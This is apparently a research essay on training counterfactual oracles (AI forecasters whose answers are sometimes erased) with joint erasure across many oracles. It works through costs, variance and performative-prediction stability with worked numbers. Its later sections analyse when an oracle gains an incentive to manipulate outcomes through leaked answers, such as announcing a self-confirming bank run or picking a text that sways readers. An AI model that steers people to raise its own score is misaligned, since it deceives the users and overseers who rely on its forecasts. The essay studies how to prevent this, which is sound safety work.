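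Let T be the set of questions in the tree whose answers are erased, n the number of questions in T, and M′ a copy of the oracle. The loss on question Q is

L(Q) = d(H(Q | M′), M(Q)) − (1 / (n − 1)) × (sum of d(H(Q′ | M′), M′(Q′)) over the other questions Q′ in T)

The loss is the oracle's distance on this question minus the average distance on the other erased questions. If three erased questions have distances of 1, 2 and 6, their losses are −3, −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. If the copies make people more predictable and every distance falls by 1, the losses stay the same, so the copies gain nothing.

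Hubinger wasn't sure that this works, because the loss includes only erased questions. The gap is serious if every question has a 10% chance of erasure, because in 73% of the trees with an erased root, none of the three subanswers is erased. The root is then the only question in T, so n − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined. If developers leave out the subtracted average in these cases, the root goes back to its ordinary loss in the episodes where the person has read all three of the oracle's subanswers.

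Hubinger had a more basic reason for doubt. The subtracted average depends on the copy M′, not on the answer M(Q), so it is a constant when gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if M(Q) changed slightly. The network therefore receives the same updates with the new loss as with the old one, and training ends in the same place. Hubinger took this to show that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between a system that optimizes for one episode and one that optimizes for many.

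Choosing between whole networks wouldn't make the idea work. If each network's answers go into both parts of the formula, every network has a total loss of exactly zero on every tree where the formula applies, so accurate and useless networks score the same. The zero-sum loss can restrain only a system that already has the stated formula as its goal, and Hubinger knew of no way to guarantee that training would produce one.

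## What does joint erasure cost?

Complete erasure is impractical in a deep question tree mainly because people have to work out the hidden answers themselves. Forecasting oracles don't require that labour, because a machine can record an outcome such as a firm's profit. But they can still learn only from episodes in which nobody read a forecast. Such episodes are scarce, users dislike them, and what happens in them may not be representative of ordinary conditions.

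### Episodes that yield a score

If a separate, independent coin flip hides each of n oracles' answers with probability e, all n answers stay hidden with probability e^n. Using one shared coin flip for all the oracles keeps this probability at e, however many there are.

Suppose three oracles need 500 valid scores, the interval at which Armstrong and O'Rourke marked the training curves in their 26-company experiment. If each oracle's prediction is erased independently with a probability of 1%, all three are erased together in one episode in a million, so the oracles need about 500 million episodes. If a single 1% draw erases all three predictions at once, they need 50,000.

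Operators could keep separate coins and hide answers more often. To bring the joint rate back to 1% with n predictors, they would have to hide each answer with a probability equal to the nth root of 0.01.

| Oracles | Episodes needed for 500 valid scores, with separate 1% coins | Erasure rate each separate coin needs for a joint rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 million | 10% |
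| 3 | 500 million | 22% |
| 5 | 5 trillion | 40% |
| 10 | 5 × 10^22 | 63% |

With ten oracles, users of any one of them would get an answer only 37% of the time. Most of an oracle's hidden answers would be no use for training, because the other nine oracles' answers would all be hidden at the same time in only one case in 63.

Even with the shared coin, 50,000 episodes take 137 years at one draw a day. Operators can shorten this by asking many questions before each draw. If they ask about 26 companies each time, 500 scores require only 20 silences, or about five and a half years. However, a recession during a silence lowers all 26 profits together. If any two profits have a correlation of 0.1, the 26 scores give the oracle as much information about the general level of profits as about 7.4 independent scores would (26 / (1 + 25 × 0.1)).

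Rubi and Johannes say that training by erasure may be expensive and time-consuming, and that it gives up some opportunities to learn useful information. Developers can't easily recover that information. If they pool the read episodes with the silent ones in the running example, the equation for the oracle's answer becomes the same as for two oracles with separate coins, and the answer returns to 10.39.

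Christiano is more hopeful in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A sophisticated learner can get much of its knowledge from unlabelled data, and Christiano expects it to need about as much data as a learner that uses no labels. For example, an oracle could learn from ordinary records how costs and sales move together, and use the silent episodes only to learn which profit to announce. This seems reasonable for patterns that don't change when people read forecasts. Profits recorded before anyone used oracles are also safe to train on, although they go out of date.

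Christiano also thinks that strict random selection is overkill in most cases and that developers can usually do something easier. That advice is riskier with several oracles, because the obvious easier option is for each developer to choose erasures at random separately and grade its oracle only on those, which is the arrangement that fails.

### Weighting the rare episodes

Operators may want fewer silences in bad years, when users most need forecasts. If they simply lower the erasure rate in those years, the oracle learns mostly from good ones. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each score by the probability π that the episode would be silent:

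weighted score = (I_A / π) × S(F, o)

Here I_A is 1 if the episode is silent and 0 otherwise. An episode with a 1% chance of silence therefore has a weight of 100 if it is silent and 0 if it isn't. The expected weighted score is E(S | A) whatever the value of π, so the objective stays correct. If π is the same in every episode, the weight for silent episodes is constant and the operators can leave it out.

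In the earlier example, the firm's unread profit is 9 in good years and 3 in bad years, which are equally common. Suppose the operators hide forecasts in 1% of good-year episodes and 0.1% of bad-year episodes. Then 2,000 episodes include about ten graded episodes from good years and one from a bad year, so without weights the oracle learns to answer about 8.5. With weights, the single bad-year score counts as much as the ten good-year scores combined, and the target is 6 again.

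Weighting the scores increases variance. Those 11 scores carry only as much information as 3.6 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). If the operators never hide forecasts in bad years, weighting can't help, because there are no bad-year scores to weight.

For a single episode, the variance of the weighted score is

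E(S² | A) / π − E(S | A)²

If the score were the same number s in every silent episode, this would equal s² × (1 − π) / π. That is 99s² with a shared 1% coin and about a million times s² with three separate 1% coins. To estimate the average score with a standard error of 10%, the operators would need 9,900 episodes with the shared coin and about 100 million with the separate ones.

Some of this variance arises only because the number of silences is unpredictable. Operators can remove that part by dividing the total by the actual number of silences, though this introduces a slight bias. But real scores vary from one silence to the next, so an accurate average still requires many silences.

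Large weights also disrupt gradient descent. If developers train an oracle on half the squared error, each graded episode moves its answer by the product of the step size, the weight and the error. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 100, the answer moves all the way to the latest outcome, so one silence overwrites everything the oracle learned from earlier ones. Developers can prevent this with a step size 100 times smaller, but then the weight no longer speeds up learning.

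### Experiments on social networks

Statisticians have a closely related problem when they experiment on people who influence one another. In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) studied how a company such as Facebook can test a new social feature. The company gives the feature to some users at random and wants to know, among other things, how people would behave if nobody had it. On the simplest definition, a user provides evidence about that case only if neither the user nor any friend has the feature. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each user gets the feature, someone with ten friends meets this condition with probability (1/2)^11, or one in 2,048.

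Their remedy is to divide the network into clusters and toss one coin per cluster. The exponent is then the number of clusters containing the user or a friend. If the 11 people belong to three clusters, the probability rises to one in eight. A later review, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), likewise reports that these probabilities shrink exponentially as neighbourhoods grow and that assignment by cluster can stop them from approaching zero.

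Clusters can also be too large. Ugander and colleagues calculated the variance for a ring in which every user has two neighbours, all users respond equally to the feature, and nobody responds without it. In units of the squared response divided by the number of users, the variance is 7.5 with a separate coin flip for each user. With clusters of c users it is c/2 + 2 + 4/c, which is lowest for clusters of three, at about 4.8. Clusters of 30 give 17.1, which is worse than having no clusters, because one coin flip then decides the assignment of 30 users and the experiment has few independent flips.

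For oracles, a hidden answer corresponds to a user without the feature, and a shared coin corresponds to a single cluster. The exponential loss and its remedy both apply to oracles. The penalty for large clusters does too, so operators shouldn't have oracles share a coin if their answers don't affect the same outcomes.

Cluster boundaries matter much more for oracles, because erasure is rare. Imagine a ring road with a traffic oracle in every town, where a town's traffic depends on its own forecast and those of the two neighbouring towns. The operators group the towns in threes and erase each group's forecasts together, independently of other groups, in 1% of episodes. The middle town in each group gets a valid score whenever its group is erased. A town at the edge also needs the next group to be erased, which happens in the same episode only 0.01% of the time. If each group were erased with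 50% probability, needing a second group would only halve the rate of valid scores. The operators could redraw the boundaries at random for each episode, so that every town is in the middle a third of the time and gets a valid score in about 0.34% of episodes.

Some networks have no clear clusters. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026) show in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* that the variance of cluster designs can then grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. They propose a design in which every unit draws a random number. A unit whose number is lower than all its neighbours' becomes a test unit, and none of its neighbours receive the treatment. A unit with d neighbours becomes a test unit with probability 1/(d + 1), or one in 11 for ten neighbours. Oracle operators could use the same lottery, only on a small random share of days, to choose which answers to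 grade and which neighbouring answers to hide.

Karwa and colleagues also explain why separate coins can look so cheap. An experimenter who wants to know how a treatment affects people whose neighbours all go untreated needs an event that separate coins almost never produce. They prove that no unbiased method avoids this cost. If outcomes can be as large as M, and the required condition occurs with probability π for one of n people, the variance in the worst case is at least

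(M² / n²) × (1/π − 1)

The amount of data needed does not grow exponentially if the experimenter asks about people whose neighbours receive the treatment at the usual rate. Oracles that learn whenever their own coin hides their answer are in effect answering this easier question. Each gets a score in 1% of episodes, however many other oracles there are, but it learns what happens when people still read the other oracles' forecasts.

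Extra assumptions can reduce the need for rare events. The usual weighted estimator ignores people who have both treated and untreated neighbours. *Low-order outcomes and clustered designs* (2024) uses them by assuming that only small groups of neighbours interact. The simplest version of this assumption would treat each forecast's effect as separate from the others', and it fails for the firm. If two oracles both answer 6, the firm earns 7.8 whether investors read one forecast or both, because the first forecast they read has the whole effect. That effect can be measured only with cases where investors read neither forecast. Without them, an analyst would conclude that hiding a forecast makes no difference and would predict 7.8 for the silent world, where the firm earns 6.

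If every oracle affects every outcome, as in a closely connected market, only one cluster is possible and the operators have to rely on repeated draws over time. *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (2023) studies experiments that randomize over time as well as across clusters. In one of its examples, the strict exposure condition holds with a probability of 1.6%, so most of the data goes unused. Counting people as exposed when only most of their neighbourhood has the same assignment raises the probability to 14%. Ugander and colleagues note that some bias may be worth accepting for a lower variance. For oracles, that would mean grading episodes in which people had read some of the answers, and the bias would be the influence that erasure is meant to remove.

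### When every service stops at once

A shared coin makes every oracle go blank on the same day, so someone whose usual oracle shows a blank screen can't consult another, as they could with separate coins. Each user sees a blank screen equally often under both arrangements, but the loss can be much greater with a shared coin.

A hospital might use three oracles to forecast how many patients will be left without a bed, and postpone operations when the forecast is high. A day without one oracle might cost the hospital $1,000, and a day without two $2,000. A day without all three might cost $100,000, because the hospital would have no warning of a shortage.

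| Coins | Expected loss per day | Share of days with a valid score | Loss per day with a valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 1% each | $30 | 0.0001% | $30 million |
| Separate, 22% each | $1,600 | 1% | $160,000 |
| Shared, 1% | $1,000 | 1% | $100,000 |

Separate 1% coins cause little disruption because they almost never silence all the predictors at once, but this also means they almost never produce a valid score. If the operators raise the rate to get as many valid scores as the shared coin gives, separate coins cause more disruption than the shared coin, because they produce the same number of total silences plus many partial ones that train no predictor. The shared coin is therefore the least disruptive way to get a day of total silence, but it can't reduce the disruption that such a day causes.

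How many silences are worth buying depends on how much the forecasts improve. Let L be the loss from a silent episode, and let K be the loss per episode from relying on a forecast based on only one graded outcome. Assume that this second loss falls in proportion to the number of graded outcomes, and that the world changes enough to make outcomes older than T episodes useless. With an erasure rate of p, the oracle has pT useful outcomes to learn from. The expected cost per episode is then roughly

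pL + K / (pT)

The total cost is lowest when p = √(K / (LT)). If K is $10,000 for the hospital and outcomes stay useful for 1,000 days, the best rate is 1%. The hospital then loses an average of $1,000 a day from silences and another $1,000 from imperfect forecasts. If outcomes stay useful for only 100 days, the best rate rises to 3.2% and the total cost to about $6,300 a day. Joint erasure therefore costs the most when the world is changing quickly, which is probably when users most need forecasts.

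These figures assume that a silence lasts one day. If the operators suspend all oracles for a full prediction window after an erasure, L, the loss per silence, has to include every day of the suspension. If L is ten times larger, the best rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 and the total cost rises by the same factor.

Some silent episodes also require the operators to do something expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Contest* gives a larger example, in which a donor wants to choose among a million AI safety projects. The donor commits to picking two teams at random if the oracle's answer stays hidden, funding both for a year and comparing their results. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently do better than a random rival. For every graded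 episode, the donor has to fund a year of work by two teams chosen without regard to merit. Each team also has only a two-in-a-million chance of being picked, so the oracle has to learn from features that successful teams share.

### A world we do not inhabit

In *Contest*, Armstrong warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". This is a small worry when only one oracle among many has its answer hidden. Rubi and Johannes observe that losing one member barely affects a collection of oracles, so the world without that answer is almost the same as ours. Joint erasure hides every oracle's answer, so the world they predict differs more from ours.

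The gap between forecast and outcome grows as people rely more on forecasts. In the running example, if investors give a forecast only a tenth of its usual weight, the oracle answers 6 and the firm earns 6.18 once they have read it. With the full weight, the oracle still answers 6, but the firm earns 7.8. Heavy reliance can also change what happens when no forecast is shown. Investors who have dismissed their own analysts may then put off investing, so that the firm earns only 5. The oracles learn to answer 5, the firm earns 7.2 when investors read this, and the forecast is 2.2 too low instead of 1.8.

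With separate coins, the published forecast is almost exactly right, but only because the forecasts raised the profit. Users can't tell this from the record, so those who judge oracles by their record will prefer the contaminated ones.

Commenters on Rubi and Johannes's post disagreed about how strange such a world is. The one who proposed a world in which nobody can ever read oracles' predictions argued that it is more like ours than a world in which oracles can't exist. Another objected that people who got no answer from one oracle would build another that worked. The objector thought that ruling this out would mean supposing that no oracle anywhere gives an answer, which requires something like a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts a fact of logic or mathematics.

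Joint erasure doesn't require that assumption, because the operators can seal every answer in the set for one prediction window and observe the outcome. The objection still has some force for long windows, because people who can't build a new oracle in an afternoon might build one in a year, and the set would then be incomplete.

The claim that unread oracles are the milder change is harder to assess. It is right about history, since a day when nobody reads the oracles has the same past as an ordinary day, but the outcomes may still be further from ordinary ones. Drivers in a city that never had navigation apps know the roads and follow the signs. If every app goes blank one morning in a city that depends on them, few drivers know another route. Commutes might take 30 minutes with the apps, 35 in the city that never had them, and 50 on the morning they go blank. An oracle trained by joint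 erasure would predict 50 minutes, which doesn't match ordinary commutes with the apps or commutes in a city that never had them.

### When people want the silent-world answer

The gap doesn't matter for some questions, such as how much rain will fall, because nobody's reaction to the prediction changes the outcome. However, erasure is hardly necessary for an oracle that forecasts only rain.

The silent-world answer is especially useful for warnings. To decide whether to act, the hospital's managers want to know how many patients will lack a bed if nobody acts on a forecast. Joint erasure answers this better than separate coins would. An oracle with its own coin learns mostly from days when managers read another oracle's warning and postponed operations, so it learns to predict that there will be enough beds. Managers who believe it may then not postpone operations.

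Comparisons can also be accurate despite the gap. The donor in Armstrong's example needs to know which team is better, and the ranking stays correct if publishing it helps or harms all the teams equally. But publishing it might affect them unequally, since the top-ranked team will attract the best applicants.

An answer can also be valuable for its content, whether or not it comes true. Wei Dai's oracle, which predicts the best posts on a research forum, is useful if the posts it predicts contain good ideas. But researchers who normally do much of their work with such systems would write worse posts during a silence, and the oracle would learn to predict those worse posts.

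The silent-world answer is the wrong one when users want to know about a world in which everyone has read the forecasts. A commuter needs today's journey time on roads full of other app users, and a trader needs tomorrow's price after the whole market has seen the predictions. Rubi and Johannes write that a world without AI systems might still produce useful research on making AI safe, but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). A silent world is less extreme because the systems still exist, but it also wouldn't produce good advice about how to live with influential oracles.

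### Replacing silence with a simple forecast

Rubi and Johannes attribute many of these difficulties to the pressure users feel to find another system when an oracle is missing. They suggest a simple predictor with fixed probabilities, which can be adapted to joint erasure. When the shared coin hides the oracles' answers, the operators publish a forecast from a fixed formula, such as last year's figure for the same week. No-influence still holds, because what people read in graded episodes doesn't depend on any oracle's answer.

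Giving people a simple substitute forecast on silent days reduces both the loss and the gap. If the substitute cuts the hospital's loss on a silent day from $100,000 to $10,000, the best erasure rate rises from 1% to 3.2%, and the total daily cost falls from $2,000 to about $630. In the firm's case, suppose the substitute forecast is always 7.8. The firm then earns 8.88 in graded episodes, so the oracles predict 8.88. When people read that prediction, the firm earns 9.53, so the forecast is only 0.65 too low.

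The choice of substitute affects the answers, however. For the bank whose depositors respond to an announced probability of a run, a substitute forecast of 70% would train the oracles to announce about 72%. Whoever chooses the formula can therefore steer the outcome, although people make that choice openly and the oracles have no part in it. The formula also has to stay fixed. If the operators updated it by publishing the oracles' last visible forecast during each silence, the firm's oracles would return to 10.5.

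## What influence is left when only some answers are erased?

Hiding every answer is burdensome, so many operators will hide only some. Others will believe they have hidden every answer while copies of some still circulate. How much this matters depends mainly on q, the probability that people read another oracle's answer before the outcome is known in an episode that trains a given oracle, whose own answer stays hidden. Joint erasure makes q zero. If two oracles' answers are instead hidden independently, each with a 1% chance, q is 0.99.

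### How far the answer moves

In the running example, a firm earns b if people read nothing and 0.7b + 0.6o if they read a forecast o. Suppose all the oracles are in the same position and have settled on the same answer. That answer has to equal the average profit in their graded episodes:

o = (1 − q) × b + q × (0.7b + 0.6o)

Solving for o gives

o = b(1 − 0.3q) / (1 − 0.6q)

For the firm with b = 6, the answers are as follows.

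| q | Shared answer | Error | Erasure rate that gives this q, for two oracles with separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.02 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 6.19 | 0.19 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 7.29 | 1.29 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10.39 | 4.39 | 1% |

The error grows slowly at first. Each extra percentage point of q adds about 0.02 to the answer near q = 0 and about 0.11 near q = 1. An operator who can accept an error of 1% can let q rise to about 3%, so joint erasure doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. With separate coins, however, q is low only when nearly everything is hidden.

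The error depends on two properties of the audience. Let d be the change in profit when people read the right answer, b, and let c be the further change for every unit by which the published forecast exceeds b. For the firm, d is 1.8 and c is 0.6. The error is then

o − b = qd / (1 − qc)

If d is zero, as in Leong's example of predicted success, the error is zero for every q. Otherwise, a positive c makes the error larger than qd, because each oracle also learns from the others' errors.

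### When the answers settle

The formula assumes that the oracles reach a common answer. Each round of retraining multiplies their distance from it by qc, so they reach it only if qc is below 1. (If people react against forecasts, c is negative, and qc also has to stay above −1.)

With the firm's c of 0.6, the oracles' answers settle at any q. Suppose investors react more strongly and the firm earns 4.2 + 1.5o, so that c is 1.5. At q = 0.1, the answers settle at 6.85. At q = 0.5, they settle at 20.4, more than three times the right answer. At q = 0.7, they never settle: starting from 6, they go to 11.0, 16.3 and 21.9, and keep rising.

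Machine-learning researchers study this kind of feedback as multiplayer performative prediction. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) set out the framework in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* and proved that repeated retraining converges to a single equilibrium if a measure of total influence is below 1. That measure is the square root of a sum of squares with one term per player, so the condition gets harder to meet as players join, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out.

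A newer paper, *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), records which oracles influence which in a table called the reflexivity matrix. For oracles graded on squared error, the entry in row i and column j is the most that oracle i's best answer can move when oracle j's answer moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks in each round, and retraining converges if it is below 1.

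For two oracles forecasting the firm's profit, the diagonal entries are zero because each oracle's own answer stays hidden, and the other two entries are qc. The spectral radius is therefore qc, which gives the same condition as before. In larger networks, the two tests can give different results. If three oracles form a ring and each one's answer moves the next one's target by 0.6, the older measure is 0.6 × √3, or about 1.04, which is too large to guarantee convergence. The spectral radius is 0.6, so retraining does converge.

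If two oracles have different values of q, q1 and q2, the spectral radius of the matrix is c × √(q1 × q2), which is zero if either value is zero. For the two companies that applied different cut-offs to a shared random number, q1 is 0 and q2 is 0.5, so their answers stay at 6 and 6.9. If both values were 0.5, both answers would be 7.29. Operators who can't protect every oracle can therefore cut the loop between two of them by fully protecting one.

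Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy examples with a spectral radius above 1 in which learning fails, at least for a while. In these examples, every learner that relies on its own history builds up losses in proportion to time, over a period that gets longer as the radius approaches 1 from above. Pooling the learners' observations wouldn't help. But a radius above 1 doesn't by itself prove that learning will fail, and the paper leaves open which other systems above that threshold are learnable. In a related model, *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) found a transition from stability to chaos as learners update more aggressively.

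Silent episodes also stabilize retraining. *Partially Performative Prediction* models a setting where predictions influence all but a share α of the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable answer by at most a factor proportional to 1 − α. Graded episodes are such a mixture, and the silent ones make up the share α = 1 − q. For the excitable investors, retraining settles once more than a third of the graded episodes are silent.

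Operators might instead seek stability by penalizing answers that stray from a fixed reference, as Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest. This weakens every link in the network but also moves the equilibrium. In the case that diverged, with c = 1.5 and q = 0.7, adding a penalty with half the weight of the squared error makes the oracles settle at 17.2, even if the reference is the right answer, 6.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms* removes the condition on influence. Each learner uses a training method, such as refitting to its whole history, that is guaranteed to do about as well in the long run as any fixed model. If losses are bounded, a random mixture of the learners' past models is then stable, however many learners there are and however strongly people react. "Stable" means that no learner could have done better on average by using one different model on the data that the mixture produced.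 Suppose the excitable investors can't push the firm's profit above 30, and the oracles use separate 1% coins. Both oracles' answers climb to about 29.8 and stay there, which is stable by this definition but almost five times too high.

### How a little silence can rule out a panic

Some audiences have several self-confirming answers, and there a few silent episodes can matter more than the firm's table suggests. Take the bank with self-confirming announcements of 10%, 60% and 90%, and suppose again that the chance of a run is 20% if nobody reads a forecast. Two newspapers' protected AIs then settle where

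o = (1 − q) × 0.2 + q × r(o)

Here r(o) is the chance of a run after an announcement of o. With separate 1% coins, q is 0.99 and the AIs can settle at about 10.2% or at about 88%, depending on where they start. The high answer exists only if q is above about 0.96. With separate 5% coins, q is 0.95, so only the low answer remains, at about 10.8%.

That answer is still wrong, because the chance is 20% when all answers are erased. But there is no longer a panic, and the coins are only slightly more expensive. An operator who mainly fears a harmful self-confirming forecast may need to erase far fewer answers than one who wants an accurate baseline.

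Erasing some answers can also create a stable forecast where none existed. In the Covid-19 example, forecasts above one half defeat themselves because policy makers respond with distancing. Suppose there will certainly be many cases if nobody reads a forecast. If q is below one half, two oracles can both stably forecast a 1 − q chance of many cases. At q = 0.1, they forecast 90%, which is close to the true 100% chance when nobody reads a forecast. If q is one half or more, no forecast is stable, and the oracles' forecasts swing up and down with each round of retraining.

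### Where the remaining influence comes from

**Partly correlated coins.** Suppose each of two coins hides an answer with probability e, and r is the correlation between them. When one answer is hidden, people read the other with probability

q = (1 − e) × (1 − r)

With 1% coins, the answer is 7.27 at a correlation of 0.5, 6.19 at 0.9 and 6.02 at 0.99. In practice, the correlation will be below 1 because operators make mistakes. If every operator follows a shared draw but misses the signal 1% of the time, q is 1% for two oracles, about 9% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If people act on any forecast they can find, the corresponding answers are 6.02, 6.16 and 7.82. Schemes with more oracles therefore need more reliable operators.

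The damage from an oracle outside the scheme depends on how many people rely on it. Suppose such an oracle has settled at the self-confirming answer of 10.5, and investors with a fixed share of the money follow it during every silence. The firm earns 6.45 in graded episodes if that share is 10% and 8.25 if it is 50%, and the jointly erased oracles learn to give those answers.

Steady reliance on an outside forecast is harder to notice than an occasional leak. Recorded profits jump between two levels when people read a stray answer in one graded episode out of ten. But if a tenth of the investors always follow the same outside forecast, the profit is 6.45 every time, and the oracles' training error falls to zero.

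An oracle with an isolated audience can stay outside the joint erasure scheme, as long as its forecasts don't affect the outcomes that the other oracles predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes a similar distinction between banks that compete for the same customers, banks with separate customers who also watch what other banks do, and banks whose customers are completely isolated.

**Cached and resold answers.** A website may keep showing the last published forecast after the service goes blank, and a data vendor may sell copies. If a fifth of investors use such a copy during a silence, the oracles settle at 6.41. The formula has the same form as the one for investors who remember old forecasts, but stored copies don't fade as memories do, so starting the silence early won't help. Operators have to make old answers expire or have customers delete them. Another company's model that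 takes the forecast as an input is harder to deal with, because its output passes on the forecast's effect without looking like a copy.

Market prices can reveal a forecast to people who never read it. If 2% of investors buy a resold forecast and nobody else learns of it, the oracles' answer rises by only 0.04. But if those investors trade on it, others can infer roughly what the forecast was from the price, and the effective q may be far above 2%. Prices can also reveal a hidden answer if a trader gets hold of it before the draw and trades on it.

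Only the part of a price movement that an answer caused counts as influence. If a price matches a hidden forecast because traders and the oracle studied the same accounts, no-influence still holds. Operators who look only at prices can't tell whether a match arose this way or because the forecast moved the price.

### When a biased answer becomes an incentive to manipulate

An oracle that answers 10.39 instead of 6 is badly wrong, but it may have no reason to mislead anyone. Narang and colleagues help show the difference by splitting the slope of a player's expected loss into two parts. One part measures how well the player's decision fits the current data, and the other measures how the decision changes the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the first part, while a player that understands its own influence uses both.

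If an oracle's own answer never reaches the world in graded episodes, the second part is zero, so other oracles' answers produce bias without an incentive to manipulate. The incentive returns when an oracle's own answer can affect the outcome used to grade it. This happens if a vendor resells the answer before the draw, if a trader who has seen it moves the price, or if another oracle uses it as an input and people read the result. (An oracle that also values other oracles' scores or its own later scores has an incentive even without a leak.)

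When an oracle predicts a single number, a small leak creates only a small incentive. Suppose people see one oracle's answer in 10% of the graded episodes, where it should have been hidden. An oracle retrained without regard to its influence settles at 6.19, while one that deliberately maximizes its score answers 6.08, which is closer to the truth. Moving the answer by one unit changes the error by a full unit in properly hidden episodes but by only 0.4 in leaked ones, because there the profit moves part of the way with the answer. The score-maximizing oracle therefore gives more weight to the hidden episodes.

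Deliberately causing a panic is also a poor strategy unless leaks are very common. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run in the silent world is 20%. Announcing a certain run has an expected score of about 0.89 if people read the announcement and −0.6 if they don't, while an honest 20% has an expected score of 0.68 if it stays hidden. Announcing a certain run maximizes the expected score only if the answer leaks in more than about 96% of graded episodes.

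This reassurance doesn't extend to oracles that write long texts. A numerical forecast has one best value, and moving away from it lowers the score whenever the answer stays hidden. But a text can have thousands of versions that would score equally well if all the answers stayed hidden. If one of them would also influence readers in a way that raises the score, even a one-in-a-million chance of a leak makes that version the best choice.

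Operators could try to remove the bias by asking each oracle for separate forecasts, one for the case where people read nothing and others for cases where they read particular answers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* shows that conditioning can make the target independent of the forecast. It also proves that ordinary scoring rules may still reward incorrect forecasts, because a forecast can influence which case occurs. Choosing the case at random prevents this, as long as nobody overrules the draw after seeing the answers. Even then, the grader can score the forecast for the case where people read nothing only when every answer stays hidden.

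### Estimating the silent world from partial erasures

Separate coins rarely hide every answer at once, but they often hide one. It would be convenient to reconstruct the silent world from these common cases. If each answer has its own separate effect on the outcome, and the effects add up, this is possible for two oracles:

silent outcome = (outcome with only answer 1 hidden) + (outcome with only answer 2 hidden) − (outcome with neither hidden)

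Suppose one oracle serves domestic investors, another serves foreign investors, and each group provides half the money. Both oracles forecast 6. The firm earns 6.9 if one group reads its forecast and 7.8 if both do. The formula correctly gives 6.9 + 6.9 − 7.8 = 6 as the earnings when neither group reads its forecast, even though nobody has observed that case.

In the running example, the same investors read both forecasts, and the second adds nothing to the effect of the first. The formula therefore gives 7.8 + 7.8 − 7.8 = 7.8 instead of 6. If only some investors read both, the error is 1.8 times their share, so an overlap of 20% gives an estimate of 6.36.

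In 10,000 episodes, separate 1% coins produce only one silent episode on average. If the assumption about the audience holds and profits vary equally whichever answers are hidden, the formula is about as precise as an average over 49 silent episodes. A shared 1% coin would still be better, because it would produce about 100 silent episodes and would not require the assumption.

Partial erasures can't show whether two oracles' effects add up, because testing this requires the outcome when both answers are erased. Operators could use subscription records to estimate how much the oracles' audiences overlap, but those records miss people who hear about a forecast from a colleague or infer it from a price.

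With more oracles, the formula can allow for some overlap by alternately adding and subtracting outcomes with more of the answers hidden. This doesn't correct the estimate in the running example, which is 7.8 for any number of oracles. The firm earns 7.8 whenever investors read at least one answer of 6, and the formula always adds one more of these outcomes than it subtracts.

Using the formula to train oracles would be worse than using it once. Two of its three terms come from episodes in which people read a given oracle's own answer. If the effects add up, that answer's influence cancels out. If they don't, some of it remains. For the firm, with investors acting on the mean when they read both answers, the estimate is

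(4.2 + 0.6 × o1) + (4.2 + 0.6 × o2) − (4.2 + 0.3 × (o1 + o2)) = 4.2 + 0.3 × (o1 + o2)

If both oracles keep refitting to this estimate, their answers go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and end at 10.5. That is slightly further from the right answer than they get with separate coins, which the formula was meant to improve on. A score based on the formula would also give each oracle an incentive to steer, since its own answer would move its target.

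### What randomized forecasts can measure

One could also learn how people respond to forecasts and work backwards. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats each published prediction as an intervention that directly affects the outcome. A survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes how this turns the problem into an ordinary learning task, in which a model predicts the outcome from the circumstances and the published prediction.

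Suppose the firm's operators add a small random amount to each published forecast, compare the resulting profits, and find that the firm earns 4.2 + 0.6o. Then c is 0.6, and they can check that retraining will settle. Random variation matters because, as Mahrous and Di Pietro note, a common shock can otherwise move one system's output and another's target together, which looks like influence.

But operators can't tell from the line what the profit would be if no forecast were published. That profit is 6, while publishing a forecast of zero leads to a profit of 4.2, because a forecast of zero is alarming and a blank screen isn't. Publishing a forecast of 3 would have the same effect as publishing nothing, but operators can discover this only if they already know what happens when nothing is published.

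A few episodes in which every forecast is silenced could supply the missing fact if audiences respond alike across questions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, publishing the profit a company would earn if nobody read a forecast always raises that profit by 30%. Operators who learned this ratio from silent episodes for some companies could apply it to the others, and conclude that a company earning 7.8 after such a forecast would have earned 6 without one. The estimate assumes that investors treat all the companies alike, which operators can test by silencing forecasts for a few more companies.

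Recent work also provides error margins for estimates of this general kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive confidence intervals for settings where predictions influence their targets. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) considers several learners, such as banks whose loan models change one another's applicants. These methods measure uncertainty about quantities in the influenced world, so the firm's operators could learn nothing about the silent-world profit of 6 from a narrow interval around 10.39.

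Randomization is more directly useful for finding leaks. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare how often an event follows. If its probability is α0 after one prediction and α1 after the other, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2 × (α0 − α1)²), where s = α0 + α1

cases at the usual 5% significance level. At this size, the test will detect the influence only about half the time.

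Operators could test for leaks during joint erasures by placing a decoy forecast in the sealed storage, randomly chosen to be either reassuring or alarming. If nobody can read the decoy, outcomes should be the same on average in both groups. Suppose an alarming forecast that everyone reads raises the chance of some event from 20% to 30%. Detecting a complete leak would then take about 144 erased episodes per group. If only a tenth of the audience sees the decoy, the chance rises to just 21%, and the test needs about 12,500 episodes per group.

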